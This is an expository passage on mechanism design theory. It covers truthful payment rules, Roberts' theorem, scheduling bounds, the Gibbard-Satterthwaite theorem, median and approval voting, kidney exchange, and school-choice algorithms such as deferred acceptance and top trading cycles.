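Each term is the value a type would lose, before payments, by getting the next type's outcome instead of her own. In the example, the terms are −55, −25 and 75, which add up to −5, so the rule fails. Weak monotonicity is the same condition restricted to lists of two types.

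Rochet proved that payments can make a rule truthful if and only if it is cyclically monotone. The condition is necessary because the prices cancel when the incentive constraints are added around a cycle. It is sufficient because we can use it to construct prices that work. We set the price of one outcome at zero. For each pair of outcomes, we then find the smallest price difference that stops the types who should get the first from preferring the second. The price of any other outcome is the largest sum of these differences along any chain to it from the outcome priced at zero. Cyclic monotonicity ensures that going round a loop never raises the sum, so the prices stay finite. For example, if type 3 had valued c at 80, the rule would be cyclically monotone, and prices of 0, 55 and 80 would make it truthful.

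The condition is hard to use in practice because it covers lists of every length. *Multidimensional Budget-Feasible Mechanism Design* (2025) notes that designers have seldom used either form of monotonicity to construct rules for people with several private values. They have mostly relied on variants of VCG and on posted prices.

### When checking pairs is enough

In many settings, however, an organiser need only check pairs of types. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved that weak monotonicity is sufficient if people may have any non-negative valuation consistent with a known ordering, for example one in which a larger set of goods is never worth less than a smaller one. According to *Monotonicity and Implementability*, by Ashlagi, Braverman and colleagues, Saks and Yu extended this result in 2005 to every convex set of valuations. Both results assume that the rule uses no lotteries and chooses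 from a finite number of outcomes.

The three-type example doesn't meet the convexity condition. If the types are the corners of a triangle, Bikhchandani and colleagues show that the rule can be extended along the sides without violating weak monotonicity, and still no prices make it truthful. But by Saks and Yu's theorem, any extension to the inside of the triangle as well would violate weak monotonicity for some pair of types, so the pairwise check would detect the problem.

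With infinitely many outcomes, a rule can pass the pairwise check on a convex set and still not be truthful under any prices. The *Supplement* describes a rule that sells two identical units to one buyer by lottery. If the units are worth v₁ and v₂ to her, each between 0 and 1, she gets at least one unit with probability (v₁ + 2v₂)/3 and both with probability v₂/3. This rule is weakly monotone, but three types are enough to show that no prices make it truthful.

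| Value of first unit | Value of second unit | Chance of at least one | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The buyer in the first row values the second row's lottery at 1/12 more than her own, so it must cost at least 1/12 more. By the same reasoning, the third lottery must cost at least 1/3 more than the second, and so at least 5/12 more than the first. But the buyer in the third row values her lottery at only 1/3 more than the first, so she would lie to get the cheaper one.

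The failure comes from the infinite number of lotteries, not from chance itself. Ashlagi and colleagues show that weak monotonicity is sufficient on a convex set if the rule uses only finitely many lotteries. Conversely, they prove that if a set of valuations has at least two dimensions and is not convex, even after adding its boundary, there is a weakly monotone rule with finitely many lotteries that no payments can make truthful. These lotteries may leave some chance of no outcome. Gross substitutes valuations, for which finding the best allocation is comparatively easy, form one such non-convex set.

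### Roberts' theorem

These conditions let an organiser test a given rule, but they do not list the rules that pass. Kevin Roberts found such a list in 1979 for the case where people may place any values whatever on the outcomes. Suppose there are at least three outcomes and each of them is chosen for some reports. If truth is dominant, there are weights wᵢ for the participants, none negative and not all zero, and a fixed bonus c(a) for each outcome, such that the rule always picks an outcome that maximises

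c(a) + Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ(a).

Economists call these rules *affine maximisers*. They maximise weighted welfare plus a fixed bonus, possibly negative, for each assignment. With equal weights and no bonuses, they maximise total welfare.

For a participant with a positive weight, *Mechanisms with Payments* gives the payment that makes truth dominant as

pᵢ = hᵢ(r₋ᵢ) − Σⱼ (wⱼ/wᵢ)rⱼ(a) − c(a)/wᵢ,

where a is the chosen outcome and the sum runs over everyone else. If one multiplies her utility by wᵢ, it becomes the weighted total that the rule maximises, minus a term she cannot influence. The rest of the argument is the same as for ordinary Groves payments.

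Suppose the organisation with three posts counts Ben's values double. With honest reports, the weighted totals are as follows.

| Ana gets | Ben gets | Cal gets | Unweighted total | Total with Ben's values doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Z | Y | 14 | 14 |
| Z | X | Y | 13 | 21 |
| Y | X | Z | 12 | 20 |
| X | Y | Z | 11 | 13 |
| Y | Z | X | 10 | 10 |
| Z | Y | X | 8 | 10 |

Ben now wins X, which reduces Ana and Cal's combined value by 9, as it did when he exaggerated. He pays 9 divided by his weight of 2, or 4.5, leaving him a net gain of 3.5. His payment is also his threshold, since he would win X with any reported value above 4.5. Cal pays 4 for Y, and Ana pays nothing for Z.

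A bonus works like a subsidy. Suppose the organisation gives everyone equal weight again but adds 5 to any assignment in which Cal gets X. Giving X to Cal, Y to Ana and Z to Ben then totals 15, which beats the previous best of 14. Cal's price for X falls from 8 to 3, and he takes it.

Roberts' theorem is the counterpart, with payments, of the theorem that only dictatorships are strategy-proof when people cannot pay. Payments allow the organiser to compromise between people, but she must fix in advance how much weight each person's gains and losses receive. She cannot, for instance, give more weight to whoever turns out to be worst off.

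*Truthful Implementation and Preference Aggregation in Restricted Domains* (Carbajal, McLennan and Tourky, 2012) points out that a rule of this form may still not be truthful if somebody has a weight of zero. Suppose Emil's weight is zero, and the rule picks Dora's favourite outcome and breaks ties by choosing the one Emil likes least. Emil will then lie about what he dislikes. To avoid this, the organiser must also break ties by a truthful rule.

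With only two outcomes, payments can make many other rules truthful. The rule needs only a cutoff for each person that depends on the others' reports, so that the first outcome wins if she prefers it by more than the cutoff. Majority voting has such cutoffs, but adding up people's values with fixed weights can't reproduce it, because a majority wins however strongly the minority feels.

### Why auctions allow more rules

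The theorem also relies on people being allowed to have any valuation. *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality* (Mishra and Sen, 2010) describes a counterexample with two people, three outcomes and values between 0 and 1. The rule deducts 1.5 from the total for outcome a and otherwise compares totals, except that the first person can always have c instead of b if c is worth at least 0.5 more to her, however much the second person prefers b. If she values b at 0.1 and c at 0.7, and he values them at 0.9 and 0.1, the total is higher for b but c can win. The rule in effect caps the price she pays for overruling him at 0.5, which a rule with fixed weights cannot do. Mishra and Sen also prove that if the rule must treat all outcomes alike, the only truthful rules are weighted welfare maximisers without bonuses, even if each person's values must lie within an open interval.

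Auctions restrict valuations more severely, because theorists usually assume that a bidder cares only about what she gets. Roberts' proof uses cases in which everyone's value for the chosen outcome rises by more than their value for any other outcome. Bikhchandani and colleagues observe that this cannot happen in an auction with several bidders, because there is always another outcome that differs only in what one bidder gets, and the other bidders value the two outcomes equally.

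An auctioneer selling a single object can therefore use any monotone rule. For example, she could square Dora's report before comparing it with the others. If the highest rival report is 25, Dora wins with any report above 5 and pays 5. Fixed weights and bonuses can't reproduce this rule. *Characterizing Optimal Adword Auctions* finds further exceptions in auctions that give each advertiser one of several slots on a page.

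Useful exceptions are harder to find when bidders have several private values. *Multi-Unit Auctions* (Dobzinski and Nisan, 2010) constructs some for two bidders and multiple identical items. Its *Triage auctions* mostly charge VCG prices, but change them when a bidder gets nearly all her value from either the first item or the last. One version always achieves at least 80 per cent of the highest possible total welfare. Suppose, in that version, that Dora values one item at 9 and two at 10, while Emil values one item at 2 and has no use for a second.

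| | Dora's price for one | Dora's price for two | Emil's price for one | Emil's price for two | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0 | 2 | 1 | 10 | One item each, total 11 |
| Triage | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 11.25 | Dora gets one, the other stays unsold, total 9 |

Neither bidder's report affects her or his own prices, so truth is dominant under both rules.

Dobzinski and Nisan asked whether rules outside the VCG family could be both truthful and fast to compute. With very many items, the exact optimum is too hard to find, although fast algorithms that don't have to be truthful can get as close to it as one likes. Dobzinski and Nisan considered rules that use no randomness and whose allocation stays the same when all values are multiplied by the same number. They proved that no fast, truthful rule of this kind, even outside the VCG family, can guarantee more than half of the highest total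 welfare. Rules that use randomness can guarantee more.

### Finishing a set of tasks early

Restricted valuations do not guarantee a good truthful rule for every goal. A standard test case is dividing tasks among machines so that the last task finishes as early as possible. Each machine has an owner who privately knows how long the machine needs for each task and bears that time as a cost. The organiser pays the owners for their work.

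Suppose a rule always picks the schedule that finishes soonest, and there are two machines and four tasks that each take 60 minutes on either machine. The rule gives each machine two tasks, and they finish in 120 minutes. If the first machine instead needs only 1 minute for each of the two tasks it was given and 61 for each of the others, the rule gives it a third task, and everything finishes in 63 minutes. Its owner therefore gets the extra task when it takes 61 minutes but not when it takes 60. If each minute costs her one unit of money, the extra payment must be at least 61 for her to report truthfully in the second case and at most 60 in the first, so no payments can make this rule truthful.

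The VCG mechanism is truthful, but it minimises total working time, which can leave one machine with every task. If three tasks each take 60 minutes on one machine and 61 on two others, the first machine gets all three and finishes after 180 minutes, while giving each machine one task would take 61. With n machines, VCG's schedule can take up to n times as long as the best one. According to *Universally truthful mechanisms for scheduling* (Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2026), Nisan and Ronen asked whether another truthful rule could do better, and Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács eventually proved that no truthful rule without lotteries can guarantee a schedule less than n times as long as the best.

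Choosing at random among truthful rules helps only by a constant factor. Anastasiadis and colleagues found a random choice whose average finishing time is never more than about n/2 times the best possible. They also proved that no random choice from a finite or countable list of truthful rules can guarantee less than (n − 1)/12 times the best. Their proof relies mainly on weak monotonicity. *Tight bounds for fractional and randomized truthful scheduling* (2026) combines weak monotonicity with Rochet's condition to study rules that can also split a task between machines.

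An organiser who knows more about the machines can do much better. If each task takes one of two known times, a truthful rule by Lavi and Swamy finishes within twice the best possible time, however many machines there are. They proved it truthful by checking cyclic monotonicity. Even in this case, no truthful rule without lotteries can guarantee a time less than 1.1 times the best.

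## Collective choice without payments

Voters do not pay for the candidate they want, and United States law forbids the purchase of kidneys. In such cases, the organiser has to make truthful reporting a dominant strategy through the assignment rule alone. If people may have any preferences, few rules other than dictatorship do this. For some restricted kinds of preferences, however, the organiser can also maximise total welfare without charging anyone.

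### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

Gibbard published the main negative result in 1973, and Mark Satterthwaite proved it independently in 1975. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) states the theorem for rules that meet three conditions.

- Each person submits a strict ranking of the options, and every ranking is allowed.
- The rule is deterministic and always picks exactly one winner.
- There are at least three options, and each of them wins for some combination of rankings.

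Under these conditions, a rule is strategy-proof if and only if it is a dictatorship, meaning that one fixed person's top choice always wins.

Suppose five committee members choose between candidates K, L and M. The candidate with the most first places wins, and ties go to the earlier letter. Two members rank K first, two rank L first, and the fifth ranks M first, L second and K last. With honest ballots, K and L tie and K wins. If the fifth member moves L to the top of her ballot, L, whom she prefers to K, wins by three to two. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under every non-dictatorial rule that lets any of the three candidates win, a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting her preferences.

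### Why only dictatorships remain

A short proof using menus is enough for the case of two people and three options. Suppose Ana and Ben use a strategy-proof rule under which each of K, L and M can win.

1. If K wins and Ana changes her ranking without moving anything from below K to above it, K still wins. Suppose L won instead. If her old ranking puts L above K, she would gain by sending the new ranking when the old one is true. If it puts L below K, so does the new one, and she would gain by sending the old ranking when the new one is true. The same holds for Ben and for the other options.
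2. If both rank K first, K wins. Some pair of rankings makes K win, and by step 1 it still wins after both people move it to the top and reorder the rest. The same is true of L and M.
3. Suppose Ana ranks K, L, M and Ben ranks L, K, M. M cannot win, because Ben could then put K first and get K, which he prefers. Suppose that K wins.
4. Ben's menu does not contain L, since he ranked L first and didn't get it. If it contained M, he would get M by ranking L, M, K. But Ana could then put L first and get L, which she prefers to M. Ben's menu therefore contains only K. By step 1, Ana gets K whenever she ranks it first.
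5. Now suppose Ana ranks L, M, K and Ben ranks M, L, K. If Ben got M, the same reasoning would give him M whenever he ranked it first. But he cannot get M when Ana ranks K first. So Ana gets L here, and therefore whenever she ranks it first. Exchanging L and M in this argument shows that she also gets M whenever she ranks it first, so she is a dictator.

If L had won in step 3, Ben would have been the dictator. Step 5 needs a third option because, with only K and L, the rule could choose K whenever the two people disagree, and neither would be a dictator.

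*A Topological Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2023) also relies on the properties in steps 1 and 2, which together are equivalent to strategy-proofness when every option can win. For larger groups, *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* uses *blocking coalitions*. A coalition blocks L by K if L never wins when all members of the coalition rank K above L. When we split a coalition that can block every option by every other, one of the two parts can also do so. Splitting that part again, and repeating, eventually leaves a single person, the dictator.

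### Dropping a premise

| Premise dropped | What becomes possible |
|---|---|
| At least three options can win | A majority vote between two options |
| The rule is deterministic | A lottery over dictators |
| Every ranking is allowed | Medians, approval voting, payments, and rules for people who care only about which object they get themselves |
| Truth is a dominant strategy | Rules under which truth is best only on average, given correct beliefs |

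Lotteries offer only limited help. *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014) summarises Gibbard's 1977 theorem that every strategy-proof random rule is a lottery over rules in which either only one person's ranking counts or only two options can win. If the rule must also be *Pareto efficient*, meaning that it never picks an outcome when another would be better for somebody and worse for nobody, only lotteries over dictatorships remain. Drawing one ballot at random gives every voter the same chance of deciding the outcome, but an option that 99 of 100 voters rank last can still win one time in a hundred.

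Restricting preferences can make a rule strategy-proof by excluding the preferences that would make lying profitable. *Comparing Generalized Median Voter Schemes According to their Manipulability* explains that strategies that were not dominant may become dominant once some preferences are ruled out. Rules with payments also depend on restricted preferences. If an outcome includes what each person pays, nobody prefers paying 5 for a post to paying 3 for it, so many rankings cannot occur. Roberts' theorem describes which rules payments can make strategy-proof when valuations are otherwise unrestricted.

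### The median on a line

Suppose three people live along a road, at kilometres 2, 4 and 9, and have to agree on where to put a bus stop. Each wants it as close to home as possible. Their preferences are *single-peaked*, which means each person has one favourite point, her *peak*, and likes points less the further they are from it in either direction.

The median of the three peaks is 4. If each person's loss is her distance from the stop, the total loss there is 2 + 0 + 5 = 7, the lowest of any site. Moving the stop in either direction puts it closer to one person and farther from the other two.

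The person at 9 cannot gain by lying. With the others at 2 and 4, the stop goes at her reported point if that lies between 2 and 4, and otherwise at whichever of the two is nearer to her report. She can therefore get any point from 2 to 4, and by reporting truthfully she gets 4, the best of them for her. The person at 2 can get any point from 4 to 9, and also gets the best of them, 4, by reporting truthfully. The person at 4 already gets her favourite point.

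Placing the stop at the mean of the peaks puts it at 5, but people can manipulate this rule. If the person at 9 reports 15, the stop moves to 7, and her distance from it falls from 4 to 2. Her report can move the stop anywhere, so she could bring it to 9 by reporting 21.

Coalitions cannot manipulate the median of an odd number of peaks either. The median moves to the right only if someone whose peak is at or to the left of it reports a point to its right, and that move leaves her worse off. According to *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023), Duncan Black was the first to discuss single-peaked preferences, in 1948. He showed that the median is strategy-proof and beats every other point in a majority vote.

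With an even number of people, every point between the two middle peaks gives the same total distance. If the organiser chooses the midpoint, people can gain by misreporting. With peaks of 2 and 8, the midpoint is 5, and the person at 8 can move it to 7 by reporting 12. Always choosing the lower of the two middle peaks avoids this.

Under the median rule, truthful reporting is a best strategy for everyone with single-peaked preferences, but the median maximises total welfare only if everyone's loss grows with distance at the same rate. If the person at 9 loses three times as much per kilometre as the others, the total loss is 17 with the stop at 4 and 12 with the stop at 9. If the organiser already knew her rate of loss, he could count her peak three times and still get honest reports. If he had to ask her for it, she would have reason to exaggerate.

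### Moulin's generalised medians

In 1980, Hervé Moulin found all the strategy-proof rules for single-peaked preferences that use only people's peaks. If such a rule treats everyone alike, it adds fixed ballots to the reported peaks and picks the median of the whole list. With n people, n + 1 fixed ballots are enough for every such rule, and n − 1 are enough for the Pareto efficient ones. The table shows examples for the bus stop on a road that runs from 0 to 10.

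| Fixed ballots | All ballots in order | Chosen point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 10 | 0, 2, 4, 9, 10 | 4, the ordinary median |
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 2, 4, 9 | 2, the lowest peak |
| 10 and 10 | 2, 4, 9, 10, 10 | 9, the highest peak |
| 5 and 6 | 2, 4, 5, 6, 9 | 5 |
| 7, 7, 7 and 7 | 2, 4, 7, 7, 7, 7, 9 | 7, whatever people report |

Fixed ballots at 5 and 6 keep the stop near the middle of the road unless all three people want it on the same side. The result here equals the mean, but the person at 9 can no longer move it by reporting 15.

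Rules that treat people differently need a fixed point β(S) for every group S of people, including the empty group. The chosen point is

max over all S of min{β(S), the lowest peak reported in S}.

If β(S) is 10 for every group that includes Ana and 0 for all others, Ana is a dictator. Novikov finds that generalised medians correspond to the "active expertise" mechanisms of Burkov's school, which combine the opinions of experts who have a stake in the result.

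### Acceptable and unacceptable options

Sometimes people divide the options into acceptable and unacceptable ones and consider all acceptable options equally good. Economists call such preferences *dichotomous*. If an acceptable outcome is worth 1 to a person and any other outcome is worth 0, total welfare is the number of people who find the outcome acceptable.

An organiser can maximise this number without giving anyone a reason to lie by choosing the outcome that the most people report as acceptable and breaking ties by an order fixed in advance. Suppose Ana's honest report leads to outcome a, which is unacceptable to her, and she hopes to get an acceptable outcome b by lying. Her honest report counts for b and not for a, so a lie cannot raise b's count or lower a's. Outcome a therefore still ranks ahead of b, and her lie cannot get b chosen.

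In elections, this rule is *approval voting*, in which voters mark every candidate they accept and the candidate with the most marks wins. Steven Brams and Peter Fishburn proved it strategy-proof for dichotomous preferences. *The Obnoxious Facility Location Game with Dichotomous Preferences* (Li, Plaxton and Sinha, 2021) extends the proof to voters with different weights and shows that no group of voters can lie in a way that benefits all of them.

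A coalition can still help one member without making the others worse off. In an example from Li and colleagues, one voter accepts only the first of two candidates, two voters accept both, and two accept only the second. The second candidate wins by four votes to three. If the two voters who accept both stop supporting the second candidate, the first wins by three to two. This satisfies the voter who accepts only the first candidate, and the two who changed their votes are no worse off because they accept either winner.

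Approval voting is no longer strategy-proof if voters have more than two levels of preference. Suppose a voter likes K best, L second and M least. She should approve L if L and M are ahead, because that could help L beat M, but not if K and L are ahead, because that could make K lose to L.

Maximising the number of satisfied people can leave a minority with nothing. In *Collective choice under dichotomous preferences*, Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong (2005) study a rule that divides time, or probability, among the options that the most people accept. The rule is Pareto efficient and strategy-proof, and it treats all people and all options alike. But if two people accept only K and a third accepts only L, the third never gets an acceptable outcome. Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove that no rule can have all these properties and also guarantee each of n people an acceptable outcome at least 1/n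 of the time.

Li and colleagues also apply approval voting to facilities that some residents dislike. Suppose a power plant must go somewhere on a road from 0 to 10. The organiser knows that residents live at 1, 6 and 7 but not which of them mind the plant. If all three say they do, their distances from the plant add up to 14 if it is at 0 and 16 if it is at 10, so it goes to 10. The resident at 7 would prefer 0, but if she says she doesn't mind, the totals become 7 and 13, and the plant still goes to 10 by a wider margin.

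If the organiser also had to ask where people live, the resident at 7 could claim to live at 10. The totals would then be 17 and 13, and the plant would go to 0. When addresses are public and each resident cares about the nearest facility she dislikes, the method maximises total welfare for up to three facilities.

### Assignments and kidney exchange

The same approach works for assigning objects or partners. *Truthful Assignment without Money* (2010) shows that when each assignment is either acceptable or not, an organiser who breaks ties consistently can quickly find the largest possible set of acceptable assignments, and no one gains by misreporting. When some assignments are worth more than others, no truthful rule without payments or lotteries can guarantee more than half of the highest total value.

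In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. In *Pairwise kidney exchange*, Roth, Sönmez and Ünver (2005) consider swaps between two patients. They assume that patients are indifferent between all compatible kidneys from healthy donors, as the American surgeons they worked with largely believed. Every Pareto-efficient set of swaps then provides the same number of transplants.

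The organiser can therefore go down a priority list and include each patient if some set of swaps covers her and everyone already included. Suppose Pam can swap with Quinn, Quinn with Rosa, and Rosa with Sam. If Quinn and Rosa are at the top of the list, the organiser includes both but settles the pairs only after going through the whole list, so Pam swaps with Quinn and Rosa with Sam. A patient gains nothing by hiding a donor or refusing a compatible kidney, because having more possible partners never lowers her chance of being included.

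If three patients can swap donors in a circle, giving some patients priority may reduce the number of transplants. Roth and colleagues give an example in which including the highest-priority patient means two transplants instead of three.

A fixed priority list favours the people at the top. In *Efficiency of Truthful and Symmetric Mechanisms in One-sided Matching*, Adamczyk, Sankowski and Zhang (2014) note that choosing at random among all the largest assignments would be truthful and treat people alike, but finding all of them can take too long. In *Random Matching Under Dichotomous Preferences*, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2004) instead draw the priority order at random. They also describe a truthful rule that makes people's chances of an acceptable partner as equal as possible. Under that rule, no coalition on one side of the market can gain by lying.

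### When tie-breaking spoils the incentive

The order used to break ties must not depend on the reports, or someone may gain by misreporting. Suppose Ana accepts K and L, Ben accepts only M, and the organiser breaks ties in favour of whoever accepts fewer options, and then alphabetically. If both are honest, M wins because Ben accepts fewer options. If Ana reports only K, they each accept one option, and K wins because it comes first alphabetically.

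A fixed order for breaking ties may not make truthful reporting the best strategy when people care how many of their chosen projects are funded. *Shortlisting Rules and Incentives in an End-to-End Model for Participatory Budgeting* (2020) gives an example with seven projects of equal cost and a budget for four. One resident wants projects 1 to 4, and another wants 4 to 7. The organiser funds the set of four projects with the most approvals in total. If several sets tie, {1, 2, 3, 5} is chosen first and {4, 5, 6, 7} second. If both residents report truthfully, {4, 5, 6, 7} is funded and the first resident gets only one wanted project. If the first resident leaves out project 4, all seven projects have one approval each, so {1, 2, 3, 5} is funded and that resident gets three.

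With honest reports, only sets that include project 4 reach the highest total, so the organiser funds projects 4 to 7. If the first resident leaves out project 4, every set of four has the same total, and the organiser funds projects 1, 2, 3 and 5. She then gets three of her projects instead of one. Breaking ties project by project in a fixed order removes her incentive to misreport.

That remedy fails when costs differ. Suppose the budget is 12 and three residents want the following projects.

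| Resident | Projects wanted | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6, 7 and 8 | 3 |
| Second | 4 and 5 | 6 |
| Third | 1, 2 and 3 | 4 |

If everyone reports honestly, the projects funded within the budget can have at most three approvals in total, and the tie-break selects projects 1, 2 and 3. If the first resident reports 5, 6 and 7 instead, project 5 has two approvals and the three projects have four in total. They cost exactly 12, so the organiser funds them, and the first resident gets two of her projects instead of none.

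### Ideal mixtures

People may also want a mixture of things, such as time in several facilities. *Fractional Assignment with ℓ1 Preferences* (Kawase, Suksompong and colleagues, 2026) studies n people who share n objects. There is one unit of each object, and each person receives one unit in total. Each person reports her ideal mixture, and her loss is the sum, over all objects, of the absolute difference between the amount she wants and the amount she gets.

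An assignment minimises the total loss exactly when it meets three conditions. If requests for an object exceed its supply, nobody gets more of it than she asked for. If requests fall short of the supply, nobody gets less than she asked for. If requests equal the supply, everyone gets what she asked for. Many assignments usually meet these conditions, and Kawase and colleagues propose two ways to choose one.

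The *water-filling* mechanism increases everyone's share of every object at the same speed. A share stops growing when it reaches the amount requested or the object runs out. The mechanism then uses what is left to complete people's shares. The *quadratic programming* mechanism picks the assignment with the smallest sum of squared shares among those with the lowest total loss.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal share a laboratory, a workshop and an archive, each of which holds one person at a time. Ana wants to spend all her time in the laboratory, while Ben and Cal each want to divide theirs equally between the laboratory and the workshop. The table lists shares of time in the laboratory, workshop and archive, in that order.

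| | Ideal | Water-filling | Quadratic programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3, 0, 2/3 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 |
| Ben | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 |
| Cal | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 |

The total loss is 2 under both mechanisms. Kawase and colleagues prove that both are strategy-proof, always minimise total loss, and give people with the same ideal the same shares. They also prove that under either mechanism, nobody prefers another person's shares to her own.

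Only water-filling also prevents groups from gaining by misreporting together. The proof shows that a group cannot increase the total amount of any object that its members receive and actually want. Quadratic programming can be much better for the worst-off person. In the example, Ana gets half of her ideal mixture instead of a third. With n people, the worst-off person's share of their ideal mixture can be n/2 times as large as under water-filling, and it is never less than half as large.

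### Outcomes on a curved boundary

The median requires points that lie in order along a line, and a closed curve has no such order. Suppose three people must choose a site on a ring road numbered like a clock face, and their favourite points are 1, 5 and 11. If the organiser treats the numbers as a line and takes the median, the site is at 5, directly opposite the person at 11. She can report 1 instead, which moves the site to 1, only two hour marks from her favourite point.

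No other way of combining the reports solves this problem. Chen and Wang (2026), in *Strategy-proof choice on strictly convex frontiers*, study outcomes that must lie on the boundary of a solid body in two or more dimensions, where the boundary contains no straight segments, such as a circle or sphere. Each person reports a direction and prefers outcomes that lie further in that direction. On a circle or sphere, this means preferring outcomes closer to a favourite point.

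Chen and Wang prove that if a deterministic rule is strategy-proof and respects unanimous reports, one fixed person always gets her favourite point. For spheres, this answers a question that Chatterjee and co-authors raised in 2015. For two people, the proof shows that one person's menu is either the whole boundary or only the other person's favourite point. Because the other person must also have no incentive to misreport, the menu cannot switch between these two forms as reports change, so the same person always gets her favourite point.

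If the outcome may lie inside the body, rules other than dictatorship become possible. The organiser can then choose a weighted average of people's favourite points, with fixed weights. Suppose the body is a disc of radius 1, Ana wants to go as far east as possible and Ben as far north. With equal weights, the outcome is half a unit east and half a unit north of the centre. In the bus stop example, the person at 9 could offset the others' reports by naming a point beyond her own peak. Ana cannot do this, because her favourite point is already the easternmost in the disc and no other report can move the outcome further east.

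This depends on Ana caring only about how far east the outcome lies. If she wanted the outcome as close as possible to the easternmost point, she could gain by reporting a point on the edge somewhat south of it. This would offset part of the northward shift from Ben's report and could reduce the outcome's distance to the easternmost point from about 0.71 to 0.62.

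## Assigning indivisible things without payments

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which allows only dictatorships, does not apply to the six ways of filling the three posts, because it assumes that people can rank the outcomes in any order. Ana cares only about her own post, so she is indifferent between the two assignments that give her X. Once she has taken X, Ben can choose between Y and Z without affecting her. When a committee elects a candidate, giving Ben a say takes options away from Ana, because both get the same result.

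Hylland and Zeckhauser also assume, in their study of assigning people to positions, that each person cares only about their own assignment. This assumption fails if, for instance, students care who else will live in their dormitory. When it holds, an organiser can choose among several strategy-proof rules that use only each person's ranking of the items.

### Serial dictatorship

The simplest of these rules, *serial dictatorship*, puts people in a fixed order and gives each person her favourite among the items that are left. What the people ahead of her get does not depend on her report, so she cannot change what is left when her turn comes. Those items are her menu, and an honest report gets her the one she likes best.

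Roth (1982), in *The Economics of Matching*, compares the procedure to the football draft and shows that it is also Pareto efficient. The first person has her favourite, so any change that hurts nobody must leave her with it. The second person has her favourite of what remains, so she must keep hers too, and the same reasoning applies to each person down the order.

Pareto efficiency guarantees little in the running example, because Ana, Ben and Cal all prefer post X to Y and Y to Z. Any exchange would give at least one of them a worse post, so all six assignments are efficient, and the order alone decides which one they get.

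| Order | Ana gets | Ben gets | Cal gets | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Cal, Ben | X | Z | Y | 14 |
| Ben, Cal, Ana | Z | X | Y | 13 |
| Ben, Ana, Cal | Y | X | Z | 12 |
| Ana, Ben, Cal | X | Y | Z | 11 |
| Cal, Ana, Ben | Y | Z | X | 10 |
| Cal, Ben, Ana | Z | Y | X | 8 |

In *random serial dictatorship*, the organiser draws the order by lot. In this example that amounts to drawing lots for the posts, so the average total is again 11⅓. The rule cannot do better here because the organiser cannot tell from a ranking that Cal likes Y almost as much as X.

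### Immediate and deferred acceptance

Public schools usually don't all use the same priority order. One may favour siblings of its pupils, and another may favour children who live nearby. Suppose schools A, B and C have one place each. A and C give priority to students 1, 2 and 3 in that order, while B's order is 2, 3, 1. Students 1 and 2 rank the schools A, B, C, and student 3 ranks them B, A, C.

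Under *immediate acceptance*, also called the Boston mechanism, each school first considers the students who listed it first and gives them permanent places in order of priority. It then considers those who listed it second. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) names Boston, Cambridge, Charlotte, Denver, Minneapolis and Seattle among the districts that used it.

When everyone reports honestly, student 1 gets A and student 3 gets B in the first round. Student 2 has the highest priority at B, but B is already full when A rejects her, so she ends up at C. If she lists B first, she gets it. Her menu contains B and C, and reporting honestly gets her the worse of the two.

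Harvard College introduced a rule of this kind in 1977 to assign students to houses, with priorities drawn by lot. Hylland and Zeckhauser report that administrators believed many students answered strategically that year.

In *deferred acceptance* (DA), which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described in 1962, schools accept students provisionally. Each student applies to her first choice. Each school holds its highest-priority applicant and rejects the others, who apply to their next choices. A school drops the student it is holding if someone with higher priority applies. Places become final only when no rejected student has anywhere left to apply.

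In the example, A again rejects student 2, but when she applies to B, B drops student 3 to admit her. Student 3 then applies to A, is rejected, and goes to C. Student 2 thus gets B with an honest report and loses nothing by trying A first.

The result is *stable*, meaning that any school a student prefers to her own is full, and everyone it admitted has higher priority than she does. The school rejected her in favor of someone with higher priority, and would have replaced that person only with someone of still higher priority.

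### The menu in deferred acceptance

It is less obvious that no other lie can help. Gonczarowski and colleagues prove it by finding each student's menu.

The organiser removes the student and runs the procedure with the roles reversed. Schools offer their places to students in order of priority, and each student holds her best offer so far. The removed student's menu, M, is every school that ranks her above a student it ends up with, and any school with a free place that finds her acceptable. M does not depend on her report. It is also the set of schools that would make her an offer if she took part but refused every offer.

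The proof uses Roth's 1986 theorem that the same students go without a place in every stable assignment. Let h be the school that ordinary DA gives her.

1. h is in M. Suppose she lists only h. The assignment DA produced is still stable, so she must have a place in every stable assignment, including the one that results when schools make the offers. That place can only be at h, so h makes her an offer. Up to that moment she has refused everyone, so h would also have made the offer if she had planned to refuse everybody.
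2. No school she prefers to h is in M. Suppose she lists only the schools she prefers to h. They all rejected her under DA, so DA now leaves her without a place. By the same theorem, she also has no place when schools make the offers, so none of the schools on her list makes her one. None of them is therefore in M.

DA thus always gives her the best school in a set she cannot influence. If DA leaves her without a place, then by the second step M contains no school she would accept.

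### Top trading cycles

Respecting priorities can leave students with places they would rather exchange. Suppose student 1 now ranks the schools B, A, C, and everything else stays the same. Students 1 and 3 apply to B, which rejects student 1. She applies to A and displaces student 2, who applies to B and displaces student 3. Student 1 ends up at A and student 2 at B, but each prefers the other's school.

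*Top trading cycles* (TTC), which Shapley and Herbert Scarf published in 1974, lets them trade. Each student points to her favourite remaining school, and each school points to its highest-priority remaining student. Because there are finitely many students and schools, at least one cycle must form. Every student in a cycle gets the school she points to, and the process repeats with the remaining students and schools. Here student 1 points to B, B points to student 2, student 2 points to A, and A points to student 1. Student 1 gets B, student 2 gets A, and student 3 gets C.

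TTC is Pareto efficient, but its result here is not stable. Student 3 prefers B to C and has higher priority at B than student 1, who got the place.

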